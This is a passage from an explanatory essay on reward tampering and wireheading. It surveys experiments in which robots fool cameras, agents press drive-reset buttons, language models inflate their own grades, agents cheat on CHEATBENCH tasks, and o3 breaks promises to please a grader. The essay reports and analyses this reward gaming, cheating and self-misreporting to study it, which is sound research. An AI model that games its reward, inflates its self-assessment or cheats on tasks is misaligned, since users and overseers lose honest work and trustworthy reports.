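The remedy also depends on detecting the penalised acts. Subtracting the number of those acts from the count gives the number of loads delivered, so the penalty in effect adds a sensor that supplies the information the original one lacked. In a real house, detecting dirt under rugs might be as hard as measuring cleanliness directly.

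The penalty probably wasn't enough by itself either. Half of each batch of training data came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent slipped back towards delivering nothing. Osei also trained and tested both agents on a single layout, so the second agent may not clean honestly in other layouts.

### Accident or interference

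These robots found several ways to earn reward without doing their tasks, but not all of these involved interfering with a sensor. When the arm opened the wrong drawer, the camera showed clearly which drawer was open, but the reward model scored the image incorrectly. The hand in front of the object and the rug over the dirt, however, each made the sensor's reading depend less on what it was supposed to measure, which comes close to tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition.

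An agent interferes with a sensor deliberately only if it acts because of the effect on the sensor, and none of these experiments shows that. Training by trial and error strengthens whatever behavior scored well, and the agent needn't know why it did. Osei's agent could easily have covered dirt by chance, since that takes a single action, whereas an honest delivery takes a long series of correct moves. A small network can learn to "use the rug on dirty squares" without any idea of a sensor.

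Researchers could test for this by moving the camera after training and letting the robot see its new location, without training the robot further. If the robot had only learned a rewarding hand position, it would return its hand there, and the camera would show the gap between the hand and the object. If it moved its hand into the camera's new line of sight to the object, it would be keeping track of the camera. Doing so even when a real grasp was just as easy would be much stronger evidence that the robot was trying to control the picture.

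The choice of remedy would depend on why the robot blocks the camera's view. If it has stumbled on a mistake in the reward model, correcting the mistake and retraining may be enough. But if it is keeping track of the camera, it may look for another way to block the view.

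## Agents that can set their own reward signal

The robots in the previous section had to mislead a camera or a reward model to earn reward without doing their tasks. In two other experiments, researchers made this much easier by letting agents set part or all of the reward themselves. Many of the agents then did badly at their tasks, but this doesn't show that they wanted the signal for its own sake. The people who stimulated their own brains already had families and plans when they got their buttons, whereas these agents controlled the signal from the first step of their training with reward and had no chance to learn the task from that training first.

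### A button that relieves every need

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to play a small computer game in which they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ 640),

so a quick finish was worth nearly 1. An untrained agent seldom reaches the goal by chance, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. Metoyer modelled these on hunger. The agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew a little with every step, and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The agent's total "drive" was the sum of the squares of its needs,

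D = (need 1)² + (need 2)² + (need 3)²,

and each step earned a reward equal to the fall in D. At the start, D was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

In half of the main runs, the agent also had a button that reset all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, pressing it tampers with the reward function's inputs.

Agents with the button learned to solve the game in 2 of 80 runs, and agents without it in 71 of 80. In a second game, where they had to unlock a door and pick up a ball, agents with the button succeeded in none of 20 runs and agents without it in all 20. The nine failures without the button all came from a version of the first game in which the needs grew quickly. Those agents kept picking up and dropping the key, which relieved the same need each time. In a version where the needs grew even faster, agents that did this lost reward overall because their other two needs stayed near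 the maximum.

### Why solving the game still paid more

The button can't earn an agent more than 0.75 in an episode, however often the agent presses it. Each step's reward is the drive before the step minus the drive after it, so when the rewards are added up, everything between the first and last values cancels:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + ... + (D_last−1 − D_last) = D₀ − D_last ≤ 0.75.

The total reward can't exceed 0.75 because D is never negative. Pressing the button sets D to zero, which is an ordinary value for D, so the sum works the same way with or without the button. Later presses only recover the reward the agent has lost as its needs grew again. The cap also holds if the agent gives less weight to later rewards.

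An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75. An agent that presses the button once and then walks to the goal in 17 steps, the typical length of the shortest route, earns about 1.7: 0.75 for the press, minus about 0.03 as its needs grow back at the slower of the two rates, plus 0.97 for finishing. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each game, with later rewards discounted slightly, and found a route to the goal worth at least 1.46 in every layout. The best of these routes included one or two presses.

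The button gave little advantage to an agent that played well. In a simplified version of the game, the best plan that used the button beat the best plan without it by only 0.012 or 0.048, depending on how fast the needs grew. An agent on its way to the goal already relieves its needs by picking up the key and opening the door.

### Agents that stayed close to random

After training, the agents with the button chose almost evenly among the seven available actions, so they hadn't settled on a plan. Metoyer measured how evenly the agents spread their choices, on a scale where an agent that picks every action equally often scores 1.95 and one that always picks the same action in a given situation scores 0. The typical scores were between 1.84 and 1.94 with the button and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it.

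A random agent would spend 14% of its steps pressing the button. The trained agents spent between 6% and 27%, depending on the setting, and in two of the four settings they pressed less often than chance. These rates alone prove little, because a few presses are enough to keep the needs low. But an agent that was good at seeking reward would also have finished the game, since finishing more than doubled the total reward. Nearly all the agents had reached the goal at some point, half of them within about the first 27,000 of their 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only seven had partly learned to get there before they lost the ability. The rest had found the goal by luck and never learned to repeat it. Because these agents failed to learn, their behavior is little evidence of what they would have preferred.

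In one setting, 11 of 20 agents solved the game with the task reward alone. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but adding the button as well cut it to one. Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that the frequent small rewards for pressing the button may outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, so it can keep its needs low without learning anything.

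Charging for each press solved the problem:

| Penalty per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, a typical agent pressed the button 27 times in an episode, losing 0.27 but still making a net gain. At 0.1, the same 27 presses would have lost it 2.7, far more than the 0.75 it could gain from the button, so the agents needed a better strategy than careless pressing. Metoyer had expected 0.1 to be too little and had predicted that only about three of the 20 agents would solve the game.

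AI safety researchers have proposed capped rewards as a safer design, because an agent has little to gain by exploiting them. These results show that a cap may not be enough if the agent can get most of the maximum reward without effort. But Metoyer used only one training method, and didn't vary the setting that controls how strongly that method encourages random behaviour. That setting could matter a lot for the agents whose behaviour stayed almost random.

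### A button that never runs out

Metoyer's button pays little the second time. Africa and Ting prove what happens when control of the observation keeps paying. In their proof, the reward depends only on what the agent observes. Suppose one action always produces an observation worth 1, the highest possible reward, and is available in every state. Actions that do the task earn at most r on average, where r is below 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is also below 1. An agent that controls its observation at every step then gets

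1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − γ).

No plan can do better, because every step earns the maximum. An agent that does the task for one step, and then does whatever is best, gets at most

r + γ ÷ (1 − γ).

If the agent sets its reward to the maximum of 1 at every step, the plan is worth 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A plan that begins with an honest step earning r is worth at most r + γ ÷ (1 − γ), which is 1 − r less. If γ is 0.9 and r is 0.8, the first plan is worth 10 and the second at most 9.8. Ring and Orseau's agent had to suspect that it had a delusion box, whereas this agent is assumed to be able to control its reward.

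Africa and Ting conclude that wireheading is favoured when three conditions hold:

1. The agent can influence how its reward is measured.
2. It keeps this influence from one round to the next.
3. The false reward stays higher than the honest one for a sustained period.

Metoyer's button meets the first two conditions but not the third, which is why the best plan there still included the task. A large enough penalty for controlling the observation would also make the third condition fail. If r is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.3, an action that earns 1 is worth only 0.7 after the penalty, which is less than the 0.8 the agent gets from a step in which it leaves the observation alone.

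The proof covers what the best policy would do, and a trained agent may not find the best policy.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested the idea on two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news stories in one sentence. In one version of the experiment, the model graded each of its answers between 0 and 1, and this grade was its reward. In a second, the model still graded itself, but its reward was an external score of the answer. In a third, the reward was the external score and the model did not grade itself. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

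Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average external score. When the grade was the reward, inflation on the summaries reached about 0.92 out of a possible 1. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the external score was the reward. Inflation on the film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suspect that models inflate more when it is less clear what a good answer is, because honest work then seems less likely to bring a high reward.

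When the grade no longer affected the reward, inflation on the summaries fell from 0.92 to about 0.55, and little or none remained on the other two tasks. The models graded themselves in both versions, so the difference of about 0.37 came from the grade's effect on reward. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to overconfidence. Some of it may come from the external score, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score well below 1, so a fairly high grade for it could be reasonable.

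Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward. But correct sums earned no reward in this version, so it's more likely that Mistral could already add and didn't lose the skill in training.

A model can learn to give itself high grades without seeking reward, or even knowing that its grade is its reward. As with the robots, training strengthened whatever scored well, which here was writing a high number. To test whether a model had learned more than this habit, researchers could tell it after training that only a teacher's grade now counts. A model with only the habit would keep giving itself top marks, while one that was seeking reward should try to get a high grade from the teacher instead.

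### Does training make a system want reward?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with reward will not usually produce a system whose main goal is reward. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI system for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the processing that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the system works out that the button delivers the reward. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because it has never been rewarded for a decision it made in order to get reward. It would also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a system that presses buttons instead of putting rubbish in the bin. Hibbard gave much the same reason for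 not taking methamphetamine.

Turner argues that training doesn't necessarily produce systems that want reward just because it favours systems that earn a lot of it. Training favours everything that goes with reward just as strongly. If a system always works in a blue room, its training is equally consistent with wanting blue walls, but nobody expects it to want them. Similarly, evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but most people want other things. Training could still produce systems that want reward. Turner thinks that people care about reward to some extent, and guesses that most would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

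Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a more worrying conclusion about an idealised agent that uses its observations to work out what its goal is. In the apricot example, such an agent might consider two possibilities: that its goal is an apricot on the plate, or that its goal is the arrival of the signal. If the observer never makes a mistake, both predict exactly the same rewards, so

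odds that the goal is the signal, after training = odds before training × 1.

An agent that starts with odds of 1 to 4 still has those odds after a thousand apricots. If it then takes over the button and receives the reward, that also fits the second possibility. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can rule this possibility out, which gives the agent a reason to take control of its reward. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they also conclude, under two assumptions, that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

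The two arguments are mostly about different agents. Cohen and colleagues' agent treats reward as information about what it should want, while Turner's has acquired wants from past rewards and uses those to decide whether to press the button. Turner agrees that an idealised reward-maximiser would take control of its reward, but he doubts that real training produces anything like one.

Critics of Turner think that real systems could become more like the idealised agent. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of training methods. Even a simple method might produce a network that has learned by itself to plan for reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares a capable AI system to a grizzly bear that does tricks for fish but no longer needs to do them once it understands where the fish come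 from.

Neither experiment settles the dispute. Both used training methods that Turner's essay covers, but he accepts that a system will learn to press its reward button more if it happens to press it early in training. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can foresee the effects of pressing it, and in both experiments the agents could press it from the start. Metoyer's agents are also poor examples of the advanced planners that Cohen and colleagues describe, because such a planner would have pressed the button once or twice and then collected the larger reward at the goal.

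### Language models that already know about graders

Turner has since dropped one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system would acquire other values before it could think about reward, much as children love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its training with reward begins. If reasoning about what would please a grader raises the model's score, training can strengthen that kind of reasoning.

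Language models do exploit their tasks, but this doesn't show that they want reward or would set their own reward signal. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents assignments that clearly called for honest work but left a way to cheat. In one assignment, an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image file pointed to another file containing the answer. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. While designing a protein, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs and then opened them in its next step. In the photograph task, an agent that wants to hand in the right coordinates has as much reason to cheat as one that wants reward, and opening the answer file doesn't change any reward signal.

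Direct tampering seems much rarer. In a 2024 experiment that Metoyer cites, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on tasks that were easy to exploit, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The low rate fits Turner's prediction, but the few cases show that learning to exploit tasks can sometimes lead to tampering with the reward itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed driven mainly by learning how they were scored.

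The best evidence on motives comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader also changed its behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in its instructions or take it for a test. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

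They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise are the share broken divided by the share kept. In the later version, the belief about the grader multiplied these odds by

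(0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68,

compared with about 2 in the earlier one. The 87% was close to the later version's usual rate, so it may already have assumed that graders care mainly about finished tasks.

The invented documents might have affected the model for some other reason, so Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided with the grader more often, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. In a separate comparison, the grader's supposed preferences shifted the behaviour of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, by 33 percentage points on average, and that of a version trained to cheat on tests by 86.

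Training can make a model care more about what its grader approves of, even when its developers want something else. This is closer to wanting reward than Turner's original argument suggests. But Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. Either model could still refuse to tamper with the signal. The difference may not matter much to the supervisor when the model breaks a promise, but it matters more once nobody is grading the model. A model that wants approval for its own sake then has nothing to aim at, while the other can pursue whatever it wanted the approval for.

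Turner has said he would be proved wrong if a system trained in the ordinary way chose a higher reward signal over a finished task more than 70% of the time, in many kinds of task, and tried to influence the signal itself. None of these experiments gives a language model that choice, and it would be hard to present convincingly. Højmark and colleagues studied how models reasoned about conflicts between users and graders, and found one that sided with the users because it predicted that graders would reward that.
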